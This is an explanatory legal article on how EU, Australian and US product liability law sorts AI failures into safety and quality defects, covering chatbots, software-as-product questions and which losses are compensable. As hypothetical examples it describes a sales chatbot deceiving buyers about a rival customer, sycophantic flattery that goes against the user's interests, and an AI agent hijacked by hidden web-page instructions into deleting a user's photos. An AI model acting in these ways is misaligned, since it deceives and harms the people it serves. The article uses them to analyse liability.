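# Safety defects and quality defects: how the law sorts AI failures

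## What is the difference between a safety defect and a quality defect?

Legislators and courts in the European Union, the United States, Australia and many other places divide product failings into two broad kinds. A safety defect makes a product less safe for people, property or data than the public is entitled to expect. A quality defect makes a product less useful or accurate than the seller promised, or than is normal for goods of its kind. The label determines who can claim, from whom, for what, and whether a public authority can step in. Lawyers worked out the division for trucks, carpets and ship turbines, and courts and regulators now have to apply it to software and artificial intelligence (AI).

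A kettle that will not boil has a quality defect. EU sales law calls this a lack of conformity. The buyer can normally ask the seller for repair or replacement first, and for money back if that fails, but a guest who wanted to use the kettle has no claim.

If a kettle boils well but shocks whoever touches the handle, anyone it injures, including a guest, can claim compensation from the manufacturer. In the EU, they need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers call this duty to compensate product liability, and it covers both the injury and damage to other property, such as a scorched worktop. Product safety law also applies. Under these public rules, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, can have the kettle withdrawn or recalled. The authority has no reason to act against a kettle that merely stays cold.

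A buyer can also return a kettle that gives electric shocks to the shop, because a dangerous kettle is a poor-quality one. Most safety defects are therefore quality defects too, though most quality defects don't endanger anyone.

### Why courts keep danger apart from disappointment

The distinction is fairly recent. Nineteenth-century American courts generally required privity, meaning a contract between the injured person and the defendant, so only the dealer could sue the maker of a dangerous car. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, links the change to new technology. After the automobile arrived, New York's highest court let an injured driver sue the carmaker directly for carelessness, in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Strict liability came with mass production, and it makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product does even if the manufacturer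 took all reasonable care. A bottler can test for hairline cracks in the glass and spread the cost of accidents over the price of every bottle. A customer whose bottle explodes can do neither, and has little hope of proving what went wrong on the assembly line.

Roger Traynor, a Californian judge who had argued for strict liability since the 1940s, also set its limit in *Seely v. White Motor Co* (Traynor, 1965). A haulier's new truck bounced violently, a fault that truckers call galloping. The dealer tried for eleven months to fix it, without success. During that time the brakes failed as the haulier slowed for a turn, and the truck overturned. He was unhurt, but the repairs cost him $5,466.09. He stopped paying his instalments and sued the manufacturer. The trial court awarded him $20,899.84, for the $11,659.44 he had already paid and $9,240.40 in lost profits. It did not award him the repair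 costs because he had not proved that the galloping caused the accident.

The California Supreme Court upheld the award, but only because White Motor had given a warranty (a binding promise about the goods) in its order form that the truck was free from defects in material and workmanship. Traynor wrote that if White had sold the truck "as is", it would have owed nothing for the haulier's business losses.

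What happened to the truck later helps to explain why. The dealer resold it to another trucker, who drove it 82,000 miles without unusual difficulty. Traynor thought it more likely that the second business made different demands on the truck than that the dealer's last adjustments had cured the fault. If so, whether a truck performs well depends on the job, and a manufacturer held liable for a level of performance it had not agreed to provide would face "damages of unknown and unlimited scope". But every trucker needs brakes that work, so a court can hold all manufacturers to one safety standard without asking what each customer had in mind.

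The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in maritime law two decades later. In *East River Steamship Corp. et al. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc*, Blackmun (1986) wrote for a unanimous court about four supertankers with faulty turbines. A ring inside one turbine had almost completely disintegrated, and that ship lost part of its power in a severe storm in the Gulf of Alaska. Nobody was hurt, and only the turbines were damaged. The companies that had chartered the ships sued for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. Their claim was in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which applies whether or not the parties have a contract. The court rejected it, holding that when a product damages only itself, the commercial buyer's loss is a bad bargain, which is a matter for contract law.

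Lawyers call this the economic loss rule. Pure economic loss means lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property or data. Blackmun gave several reasons for keeping it out of tort:

- An injury can be an overwhelming misfortune for which the victim is unprepared, whereas a business can insure against a broken turbine.
- Buyer and seller can divide the risk between them, and a buyer who accepts a narrower warranty pays a lower price.
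- Economic losses spread. If the charterers could claim, so might the firms that sub-chartered the ships, then the customers of those firms, and so on with no obvious place to stop.

Without a boundary, he warned, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort".

Other courts had disagreed. In *Santor*, decided in the same year as *Seely*, the New Jersey Supreme Court made a carpet manufacturer pay in tort for carpeting that had developed odd lines but threatened nobody. Courts on that side found it arbitrary that a victim with a broken arm could also recover lost earnings while the owner of a ruined machine recovered nothing. They also thought manufacturers could predict product failures and insure against them. A middle group let users sue if a product had endangered them, even if nobody was hurt, but not if it had only disappointed them. One of the appeal judges in *East River* would have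 allowed the claim over the ship in the storm as a "near miss". Blackmun conceded that the New Jersey view raised legitimate questions. He rejected the middle position mainly because manufacturers could not plan around a test that depended on degrees of risk.

His reasons apply better to shipping companies than to households. Someone who clicks through an app's terms doesn't negotiate them, gets no discount for accepting a narrow warranty, and rarely has insurance against bad software. The holding covers only manufacturers in a commercial relationship. Traynor's version of the rule is broader because he refused to make it depend on bargaining power.

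The two judgments also differ over accidents. Traynor thought physical damage to property was so close to personal injury that he would have applied strict liability to the overturned truck if the haulier had proved the cause. On Blackmun's reasoning, even when a product breaks down suddenly and violently, the buyer has lost only the benefit of the bargain unless the breakdown injures someone or damages other property. Recovery in tort can therefore depend on what counts as the product. In *Saratoga v. Martinac* (1997), a fishing vessel caught fire and sank because of a badly designed hydraulic system. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the vessel as the product itself, but held that tort law covered the nets, spare parts and extra skiff because the first owner had added them, which made them other property.

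### The same line in Europe and Australia

In the EU, legislation separates safety defects from quality defects. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the PLD), applies to products that businesses place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injury, damage to property and destroyed or corrupted data when a product lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. It does not cover the defective product itself, so a kettle that burns out remains a matter between buyer and shop. The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988 (the GPSR), gives public authorities powers over dangerous consumer goods. Lerch's *All Agents Created Equal?* similarly reads the German literature as saying that product liability is only about safety and that nobody owes the public an optimal product.

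Australian law covers both safety and quality defects in one text. Under section 9 of the consumer law in the Commonwealth of Australia's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (2025), goods have a "safety defect" when they are less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". Courts weigh all the circumstances, including the marketing, the warnings and the reasonably expected use. A safer model that comes out later does not by itself make the older one defective. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes this regime as largely based on the EU directive and traces the test behind it to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of American case law.

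Section 54 sets the other standard, "acceptable quality". Goods meet it if they are fit for their common purposes, acceptable in appearance and finish, free from defects, safe and durable, all to the degree that a reasonable consumer who knew their true condition would accept. This test also considers the price and anything the supplier or manufacturer said about the goods. If the seller specifically points out a fault before the sale, that fault does not breach the guarantee, whereas under section 9 a warning is only one of several relevant circumstances.

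Since "safe" is on the section 54 list, an unsafe product also falls short of acceptable quality. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Guidance on the consumer guarantee as to acceptable quality and 'safe'* (2017), written jointly by the country's consumer regulators, gives the example of a phone case filled with glitter and turpentine. People drop their phones, which can crack the case and let the turpentine burn their skin. The regulators treat any such safety failure as major, so the buyer may reject the case and choose between a refund, a replacement and a repair. Compensation for the burn is a separate claim against the manufacturer. The injured person need not have bought the goods, as Nguyen notes, and dependants can recover their own losses.

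Which business has to pay varies more from country to country than the kettle example suggests. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), Australian consumers can also sue the manufacturer for damages when goods are not of acceptable quality. The kind of harm is a more consistent difference, since safety defects involve injury and damage to other things, while quality defects involve poor value.

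### Misleading the buyer

A third category depends on what a business said about its product. Suppose an advertisement promises that a kettle boils in one minute, but it takes three, as other kettles do. The kettle is safe and of normal quality, but the advertisement is false. Section 18 of the Commonwealth of Australia's Act forbids conduct in trade that is "misleading or deceptive or is likely to mislead or deceive", even if the goods are not faulty. Under EU law, a trader who misleads or pressures consumers in their decisions engages in an unfair commercial practice, which consumer authorities can stop or punish with a fine.

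A false claim can also turn an ordinary product into a faulty one, because promises help set the standard of quality. Traynor said the New Jersey carpet was defective only because the manufacturer had sold it as Grade #1. One product can fall into all three categories. The Commonwealth of Australia's guidance gives the example of a Bluetooth speaker that its maker advertises as waterproof and shows in use in the rain. Water seeps in, the battery becomes unstable, and the speaker may catch fire. The speaker does not do what the maker promised, it is a fire hazard, and the owner may have a complaint about the advertising.

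### Why a bug is not yet a defect

Engineers' idea of a fault does not match either legal one. They call a program correct if it behaves as its specification demands, and a bug is a departure from the specification. Lerch shows that software with a bug can still be safe and software without one can be dangerous. If a computer-controlled kettle displays the temperature in the wrong colour, for example, the software has a bug, but the kettle is no less safe. If the specification mistakenly omits a rule that the heating should cut out when the kettle is empty, the kettle may start a house fire even though its software follows the specification perfectly.

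The public also cannot always expect correct software, even where safety is at stake. Lerch gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. No known method solves it exactly in a practical time when there are many places, so programmers settle for methods that find good routes. It would be odd to call a product defective for failing to give an answer that nobody could have computed in time.

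Machine learning widens the gap. A programmer who writes rules by hand can, at least in principle, check them against a specification. A system that learns from data only approximates the behaviour its makers want, and they can measure how often it succeeds but cannot prove that it always will. Lerch concludes that manufacturers could reduce their exposure to product liability by choosing the less predictable technique. A bug in hand-written safety code is usually cheap to fix once found, so a court weighing cost against danger will nearly always blame the manufacturer. With a learned system, the court may have to ask only whether the manufacturer tested enough. How far this would go in practice depends on how much testing courts demand, and Lerch himself would accept approximation only where a correct solution is too expensive or computationally infeasible.

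### Four ways an AI system can fail its user

Chatbots and similar systems fail in ways that a kettle cannot. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for advice on a used car.

The chatbot might say that the car earned the top rating in a crash test that never took place. This is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact.

Or the buyer writes that the car is perfect and the price seems fair, and the chatbot warmly agrees even though the price is far above market value. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

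A chatbot on a dealer's website might tell a buyer that another customer is about to sign, when no such customer exists, because such messages led to more sales during its training. This is model deception, meaning behaviour that gives a user false beliefs in a way that serves some goal, rather than through random error.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues in practice and what its developer or user intends. Here the developer may have wanted satisfied buyers but rewarded the system in training for signed contracts. The buyer sees only the flattery or deception that the mismatch may cause.

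These failures are hard to classify, partly because the same sentence can cause very different kinds of harm. A buyer who trusts the invented crash test may merely overpay, which is pure economic loss, or may be badly hurt in a collision that a safer car would have softened. The third category is also hard to separate from the others. A kettle's advertisement is easy to distinguish from how well the kettle boils water, but a chatbot's whole performance consists of statements, so a false answer is both a product malfunction and a statement a consumer received from a business's product. It is also unclear what standard the answer should meet. White Motor's order form contained a promise for the court to enforce, while a chatbot's terms of use commonly include a warning that its answers may be wrong.

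Sycophancy is also hard to address through contract and sales law, because both depend on buyers noticing that something is wrong and complaining. Someone who buys a car on a sycophantic AI's advice goes home pleased, and may not learn how much the advice cost them until they try to resell the car.

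## When is an AI system a product, and when is it a service or mere information?

Product liability applies only to products, so if a court finds that a service or a piece of information caused the harm, it does not ask whether anything was defective. The injured person can still sue, but usually has to show that somebody was careless or broke a contract. The EU has no common rules for negligence claims of this kind. According to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by seven law professors, the details can differ from country to country. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove in AI cases.

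A kettle is clearly a product. A chatbot is harder to classify because it is software, it answers each person's question as an adviser would, and its output is text.

### Software, services and information in the PLD

The 1985 directive that the PLD replaces defined a product as any movable, plus electricity. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability Directive*, concluded that computer programs fell outside this definition. On his reading, neither the appliance maker nor the program's developer would be liable under the directive if a faulty program in a home heating system started a fire. A minority of legal writers thought a product need not be tangible.

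The PLD ends that argument. In its adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Article 4 lists software among the products. The recitals, which are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that help courts to interpret its articles, add detail:

- Under recital 13, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device, in the cloud or as a subscription over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive does not reach the content of e-books and media files, or mere source code.
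- Recital 16 makes an exception for digital manufacturing files. If a design file makes a 3D printer turn out a dangerous object, its developer can be liable. An e-book that explained how to build the same object by hand would be information.
- Recital 17 leaves out services as such, but brings in a digital service if a product could not perform one of its functions without it. Examples are live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates a smart fridge. Internet access does not count.

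Price makes no difference, so a free chatbot from a commercial company can be a product. Open-source software is exempt only if nobody develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date one day earlier. It replaced "after 9 December 2026" with "after 8 December 2026", so the directive now covers products that reach the market on 9 December. The 1985 definition still applies to products that reached the market earlier.

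The legislators deliberately left "software" undefined, and recitals 13 and 17 overlap as a result. A program that a company runs on its own servers for people to use online is a product, but a digital service is not, and many AI systems could be either.

### A newspaper column and a kidney

Most of the arguments come from two older judgments of the EU's highest court. One concerns a column that an Austrian newspaper printed on 31 December 2016, in which a herbal medicine expert advised readers with rheumatic pain to cover the sore area with grated horseradish for two to five hours. The column should have said two to five minutes. One reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and removed it only when a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain. She sued the publisher, arguing that the newspaper was a defective product.

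The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) rejected that theory. The judges classed the advice as a service and the newspaper as its medium. Only a newspaper's inherent characteristics could make it defective, and the advice about horseradish was not one of them because it had nothing to do with how the newspaper was presented or used. Neither the publisher, the printer nor the author was strictly liable, though a claim based on fault remained possible. Mantrov notes that ink that gave readers a rash would, by contrast, have been a defect in the newspaper itself. He also thinks it does not matter whether the publisher had editorial control over the text.

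Twenty years earlier the same court had ruled in favour of a patient. In 1990 a Danish hospital was preparing to give Henning Veedfald a kidney from his brother, but the fluid used to flush the kidney was defective. An artery became blocked, which made the kidney unusable. Another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and one local authority owned both hospitals. The authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because the fluid had never left its control, and that taxpayers had funded the treatment.

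In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected both arguments. It held that the defect lay in a product used during a service, "and not any defect in the service as such". A patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated, so the authority could not rely on the fluid having stayed within that sphere. It also did not matter whether the hospital made the fluid or bought it.

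The PLD now contains a version of this rule. It covers a product that a business puts into service without selling it, and its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use. A business that only uses another company's defective product is less exposed to liability. In a French case, the court held that a hospital was not liable as a producer for a heated mattress that somebody else had manufactured.

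An AI company facing a claim over harmful advice will cite *Krone*. The claimant can reply that the same newspaper could have carried any other column, whereas a chatbot's answer results from how the developer built and trained it. That makes the answer look much more like an inherent characteristic of the product. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but the court has not yet had to consider it.

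### Who is using the software?

The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes improvements to European law, suggests separating products from services by who uses the software. Software is a product if its provider releases it as a tool for other people to use. If the provider instead uses the software to do something for those people, they receive a service. The institute compares this to the difference between buying a car and taking a taxi, where only the buyer chooses, starts and steers the car.

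It proposes four questions for deciding who the user is, and offers them tentatively, until the Court of Justice rules. In its view a companion chatbot, which people talk to for company and advice, is clearly a product, while the system that picks and orders posts in a social media feed may be part of a service. The questions lead there roughly as follows:

| Question | Companion chatbot | Social media feed |
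|---|---|---|
| Who chooses this software over other means? | The person who opens the chatbot | The platform, which selects its own ranking system |
| Who decides when and how often it runs? | The person | Mostly the platform, although the person decides when to open the app |
| Who supplies the input? | The person, by typing | Mostly the platform, from other users' posts and records of past behaviour |
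| Who is the first to check the output? | The person, who reads the reply | The platform, if anybody does, since the person never sees the posts it left out |

The same software can count as a product or as part of a service, depending on who is being sued. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read a patient's scan, and the system misses her cancer. If she sues the developer, the system is a product, but if she sues the hospital, the reading of the scan is a service. If she had instead uploaded a photograph of her skin to an app herself and been falsely reassured, she would be the user, and the app would be a product.

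It is odd that human review of a chatbot's answers, which is a precaution, could weaken an injured person's claim. A company that lets the answers go straight to the public looks like the seller of a tool, and so faces strict liability. A company that pays staff to review them first looks more like a service provider, which is liable only under contract or for negligence. Human review is only one of the four factors, however.

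Other systems are harder to classify. A car dealer that puts a sales chatbot on its website has chosen the software, but the buyer decides when to ask, types the questions and reads the replies before the dealer does. The chatbot is a product when its developer sells it to the dealer, but it is much less clear whether the dealer supplies the buyer with a product or a service. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by acting on other software, accounts or services, would be harder still, because its user sets the goal and the agent may then decide when to act and what information to collect.

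### Three routes to liability

Even if a digital offering turns out to be a service, its provider may not escape the PLD. The European Law Institute describes three ways in which the directive could apply:

- The offering is itself software on the market. This is the direct route, and the one for companion chatbots.
- The offering is a service, but defective software runs in the background. A platform that developed its own ranking system could be liable as the manufacturer of that system, as the Danish authority was for its fluid. If the platform bought the system, the claim would be against the developer.
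- People reach the service through an app. The app is a product, and the service behind it might count as a related service, which the PLD treats as a component. A dangerous feed could then make the app defective.

The institute tests the background route on a feed that shows a user only negative posts until he becomes depressed and attempts suicide. A laboratory can test a bottle of fluid without performing an operation, but the ranking system is harder to separate from the feed, which is little more than the posts it has put in order. The institute accepts that the court might find the software and service too closely interwoven and refuse to extend *Veedfald* to them.

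Treating the feed as a component of the app seems the weakest route. In the recital's examples, the service helps a physical product do its job, as when a temperature service helps a fridge keep food cold. A social media app does almost nothing except deliver the feed, so calling the feed a component of the app reverses their importance. The institute wonders whether the argument is "too far-fetched".

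### One skin remedy, three versions

Recital 13 also excludes information, and this exclusion may matter more for chatbots than the exclusion of services. The European Law Institute reworks the facts of *Krone* to show where it would draw the line. In its version, a user with a skin disease searches a social media platform for treatments and finds a recipe for a horseradish poultice. The recipe gives the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes, and the user follows it and suffers serious irritation.

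In the first version, another user posted the recipe and made the typing error, and the platform's AI system displayed the post unchanged. The institute would treat this like a printed book or newspaper, so the platform would not be liable under the PLD.

In the second scenario, the AI system wrote the recipe itself from a variety of sources because it had detected the user's interest in home remedies. The wrong time now comes from the system's own operation, so the institute would hold the platform liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system.

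In the third version, somebody else again wrote the post, but the platform also holds many posts of the same recipe with the correct time. Because of faulty training, the system shows only the longest treatment. The institute would count this as a defect too, because the system's selection caused the injury even though the system wrote nothing.

This scheme fits the EU's Digital Services Act, which shields platforms from liability for content they merely host. The institute argues that the shield covers the display of users' posts but not the platform's own functions. However, an injured user cannot tell the first version from the third, because both show one wrong recipe on the screen. Only the platform's records would show that it had passed over correct recipes, so the claim may depend on whether a court orders the platform to disclose those records.

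Many chatbot answers fall between display and generation. If a chatbot looks up a web page containing an error and accurately summarises it, the chatbot repeats an existing mistake in new words. Recital 13 does not mention text that software generates, so a manufacturer could argue that such text is information whoever or whatever produced it. The institute answers that the exclusion protects content that somebody fed into a system, not content that the system generates through its own functions.

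A German court has drawn a similar line in another area of law. Techdirt's *liability* page describes a temporary injunction by the Regional Court of Munich against Google, whose AI-written search summaries had falsely tied two publishers to scams. The system had confused them with other companies and made connections found in none of the linked sources. The court treated the summary as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. It did not apply product liability law, but its reasoning would favour the person injured by a generated recipe.

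### The American comparison

American courts start from a similar position. They generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products, and have rejected strict liability claims over video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. They are divided on whether apps and social media are products. One Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

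In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, applied this distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case that a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Conway held that the Character A.I. app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The mother complained about what the characters said and about the app's design, alleging that it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway let the product claims continue because she reasoned that the alleged design defects were what made the harmful conversations possible. She was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she assumed the allegations were true. The parties later settled.

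The *Garcia* test is narrower than the European Law Institute's approach. The institute's main chatbot example is a companion that urges suicide, and the institute treats that output as something the product did. Under *Garcia*, the same words might count as an idea or expression, and the family would have to point to a design choice behind them. An invented crash-test rating raises the same problem, because it is hard to say whether a false sentence is an expression or the result of bad design.

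Free speech advocates object to the whole approach. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the case is about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, whatever the complaint alleges about design. It points out that the US Supreme Court extended the First Amendment's free speech protection to video games because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue. FIRE, a free speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without such protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

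Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a person makes any expressive choice when a company hands decisions to an AI tool. AEI calls that opinion speculative. In July 2025, the court refused the company permission to appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

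The objection is weaker against claims about a missing age check than against claims about what a chatbot says. If it succeeds, American product liability could still cover the controls around a chatbot but exclude many of its false or harmful answers.

The other main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. For AI, this defence depends on whether somebody else provided the system's answer. Fortune (2025) found no ruling on this as of October 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that the statute may not cover AI output (Boies Schiller Flexner, *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*).

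AI companies have been wary of testing Section 230 in court. When ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that a company that invoked Section 230 might provoke a ruling that AI output is not speech at all, and so lose both its Section 230 and free-speech defences. The two defences are also hard to combine, because a company that calls an answer its own expression can hardly claim that it came from somebody else. One federal appeals court used that reasoning against TikTok, holding that its recommendations were its own speech and therefore outside Section 230. But another refused to separate Meta's algorithm from the posts it distributed.

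When AI reworks other people's material, Section 230 protection may depend on how much the AI changes it. In two California cases about Meta's use of generative AI on advertisements, the court left open, as a question of fact, whether Meta had contributed enough to lose that protection (Crowell & Moring, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*). Procedure has also become less favourable to defendants. An August 2026 decision held that a company cannot immediately appeal a judge's denial of Section 230 protection, a ruling that Cope (2026) criticises in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

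Whether an AI system is a product is still unsettled in the United States. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### Questions for the Court of Justice

In the EU, national courts will decide individual cases, including whether a particular chatbot was as safe as the public could expect. But they cannot give a binding answer for the whole Union on what the directive means. A national court can pause a case and refer a question of interpretation to the Court of Justice, whose answer also binds other courts facing the same issue. Four questions are likely candidates:

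- Where does software supplied over the internet end and a genuine service begin, and is the identity of the user the right test?
- Does *Veedfald* apply to software that cannot easily be separated from the service it supports?
- Can a service be a component of the app through which people reach it?
- Does the exclusion of information in recital 13 cover text that an AI system generates, or only text that it displays?

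The answers may take years. The *Krone* ruling came four and a half years after the horseradish column, and the *Veedfald* ruling came ten and a half years after the planned operation. At the faster pace, an injury in early 2027 would lead to a ruling in 2031.

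## Which AI failures count as safety defects under the revised EU product liability rules?

Once a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the person it harmed has to prove under the Product Liability Directive (PLD) that the chatbot was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused the damage. These conditions appear mainly in Articles 6, 7 and 10 of the consolidated text of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Some claims over serious errors fail only because the user's loss was purely financial.

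### How safe a product has to be

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The reference to legal requirements is new, and the European Law Institute thinks it may help injured people where specific safety rules for software exist.

Under recital 30 of the European Union text, courts consider the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not fitness for use. One user's blind trust in a chatbot, or an engineer's better knowledge, therefore makes no difference. But the public is not entitled to expect perfection. The European Law Institute points out that an injury does not by itself prove a defect, and software errors are largely unavoidable.

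Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, and recital 31 gives the examples of machine operators who lose concentration and the behaviour of children. A developer that knows many teenagers use its chatbot would therefore struggle to call their use unforeseeable, even if its terms restrict the chatbot to adults. Courts also consider the specific needs of any particular group a product is intended for, so software for minors may have to be safer than software for the average adult.

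A system that keeps learning after it is sold can become dangerous without anyone intending it. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. For example, if a smart heater learns from a household's heating habits to ignore its overheating limit, the manufacturer cannot simply blame those habits.

Whether a product is defective also depends on the date at which a court judges it. For a kettle, this is normally the day it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the court also considers the moment when that control ends. The ability to supply updates is enough to count as control. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers never leaves the developer's control, so the developer has to keep up with rising expectations. But a court cannot call a product defective solely because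 a better one, or a better version of the same one, exists.

Poor cybersecurity can also be a defect. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page might follow them and delete its user's photographs. If the agent was defective because it was so easy to hijack, Article 13 does not allow the manufacturer's liability to be reduced because a third party, here the attacker, contributed to the damage.

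Warnings give manufacturers only limited protection. Under Recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and listing every conceivable side effect does not avoid liability. Article 15 also bars companies from excluding their liability in the terms of use. Courts do consider a product's presentation and instructions, however, and the European Law Institute thinks the directive does not fully settle how much warnings matter. A notice under every reply that the chatbot can make mistakes would probably not excuse advice to take a lethal dose, but courts might give it some weight if the user should obviously have checked the answer.

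A court may find a product defective without examining it if someone has already proved that another product from the same production series is defective. Copies of a program are usually identical, so a judgment on one version of a model could help other people who used that version. They would still have to show that the same weakness harmed them, because a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. Courts also take recalls into account, but a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

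### When a failure to help counts as a safety defect

Article 7 makes an exception to the usual distinction between unsafe and useless products. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts take into account its failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. An alarm that stays silent does not start a fire, so without the exception it would merely be useless.

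This exception could plausibly cover the melanoma app in the European Law Institute's example, which falsely reassures a user about a photograph of her skin. The app did not cause her cancer, but people use such apps to find out whether they should see a doctor before a cancer spreads, so an app that misses the cancer fails at its main task.

It would be a weak defence for the developer to argue that the app only provides information and that treatment is what prevents damage, because a smoke alarm also only warns of danger. The developer would do better to point out that the failure is a circumstance for the court to consider rather than automatic proof of a defect. Every screening test misses some cases, and the institute leaves it to national courts to decide whether the public may expect such an app to be free from the risk of error. The patient would probably have to show that the app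 misses too many cancers, or that it missed one it should clearly have caught.

She may not need the exception. If the app's answer stopped her from booking a doctor's appointment, the app put her in more danger than if she had never used it. That looks like an ordinary safety defect, if the app fell below the standard the public is entitled to expect. The exception matters more for a user who would not have seen a doctor anyway. That user still has to show that earlier treatment would have spared her some injury.

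The words "very purpose" limit the exception. A general chatbot has many uses, so the exception is unlikely to apply if the chatbot misses a suspicious mole while retouching a holiday photograph. A feature that detects suicidal messages and directs the user to a crisis line exists only to prevent harm, but the exception could apply only if a court were willing to assess that feature separately from the rest of the chatbot. A filter that detects fraudulent payments is also protective, but a claim over its failure would not succeed because stolen money is pure economic loss.

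### Safer than a doctor, or safer than a rival?

The EU directive uses one general test for defects, whereas American law commonly divides them into manufacturing, design and warning defects. The EU test leaves the required level of safety almost entirely to national courts. For example, the directive does not specify what a court should compare a cancer-detection app with, so whether the app misses too many cancers depends on the comparison the court chooses.

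In an example with invented figures, the app misses 10 of every 100 melanomas, dermatologists who look at the same photographs miss 15, and the best rival app misses 5.

Comparing the app with a person is the most intuitive approach, at least when the app replaces one. A patient may reasonably expect that using an app instead of seeing a dermatologist will not put her at greater risk. This app meets that expectation on average, because it catches more cancers than dermatologists do. But AI systems can fail on cases that people find easy, and the melanoma that the app missed may be one that any dermatologist would have recognised. If so, the app fails when the court compares it with a dermatologist on that one photograph. It is also unclear which person to choose, since somebody who asks a general chatbot about a mole might otherwise have asked a friend, not a specialist. And once most systems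 outperform people, a system that is far worse than its competitors would still pass this test.

Comparing the app with other systems avoids that last problem, because the standard rises as the technology improves. Missing twice as many cancers as the best rival looks bad by that standard. But a court cannot find the app defective only because a better product exists, or every app except the best would be defective. It can still consider the rival's record along with other circumstances. The first system of its kind may have no rival to compare it with.

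Under a risk-benefit standard, the court would consider how much money and usefulness the developer would have had to give up to make the app safer. If the developer had set the app to flag more moles as suspicious, it would have missed fewer cancers but led to more biopsies of healthy people. This approach gives the court something concrete to examine when the public has no settled expectations about a new technology. But the patient may have to identify a better design for a system she cannot inspect, and the court could find that benefits to other users outweigh her injury.

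According to the European Law Institute, lawyers disagree about whether weighing risks against benefits is helpful, and even whether the PLD permits it, and the dispute will last until the Court of Justice resolves it. The institute suggests that Article 7 can be read in a way that favours claimants, but urges caution in applying this reading. On that reading, a court asks whether the product poses a risk that people can reasonably expect it not to pose. The court need not compare the program with a hypothetical correct one or ask whether the developer could have built it differently.

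Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, so a judge could use human performance, rival systems and the cost of improvement as evidence without adopting any of them as the test. That seems the most likely outcome, and it would leave developers unsure how many errors would make a system defective.

### Which losses the directive covers

A defect alone does not lead to compensation. Only a natural person can claim, so companies cannot, and Article 6 contains a closed list of harms:

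- Death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for work.
- Destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Somebody who suffers one of these harms can claim all the material losses that result from it. If a burn keeps a cook away from work for a month, the cook can claim the lost wages, but not the same amount lost on a bad investment that a chatbot recommended, because that loss doesn't result from one of these harms. National law determines how to calculate the compensation and whether it covers pain and suffering. The PLD also ends the older rule that made people bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, as Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small software businesses in Austria.

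Under recital 21, psychological harm counts only if a medical professional recognises and certifies it, it affects the person's general state of health, and it is serious enough that it could require treatment. The European Law Institute thinks this may be narrower than the definition of damage in some national laws. The rules exclude anxiety or sadness below this threshold, and they also exclude the loss of opportunities in life. The second exclusion might matter to someone who says that a companion chatbot replaced their friends for several years.

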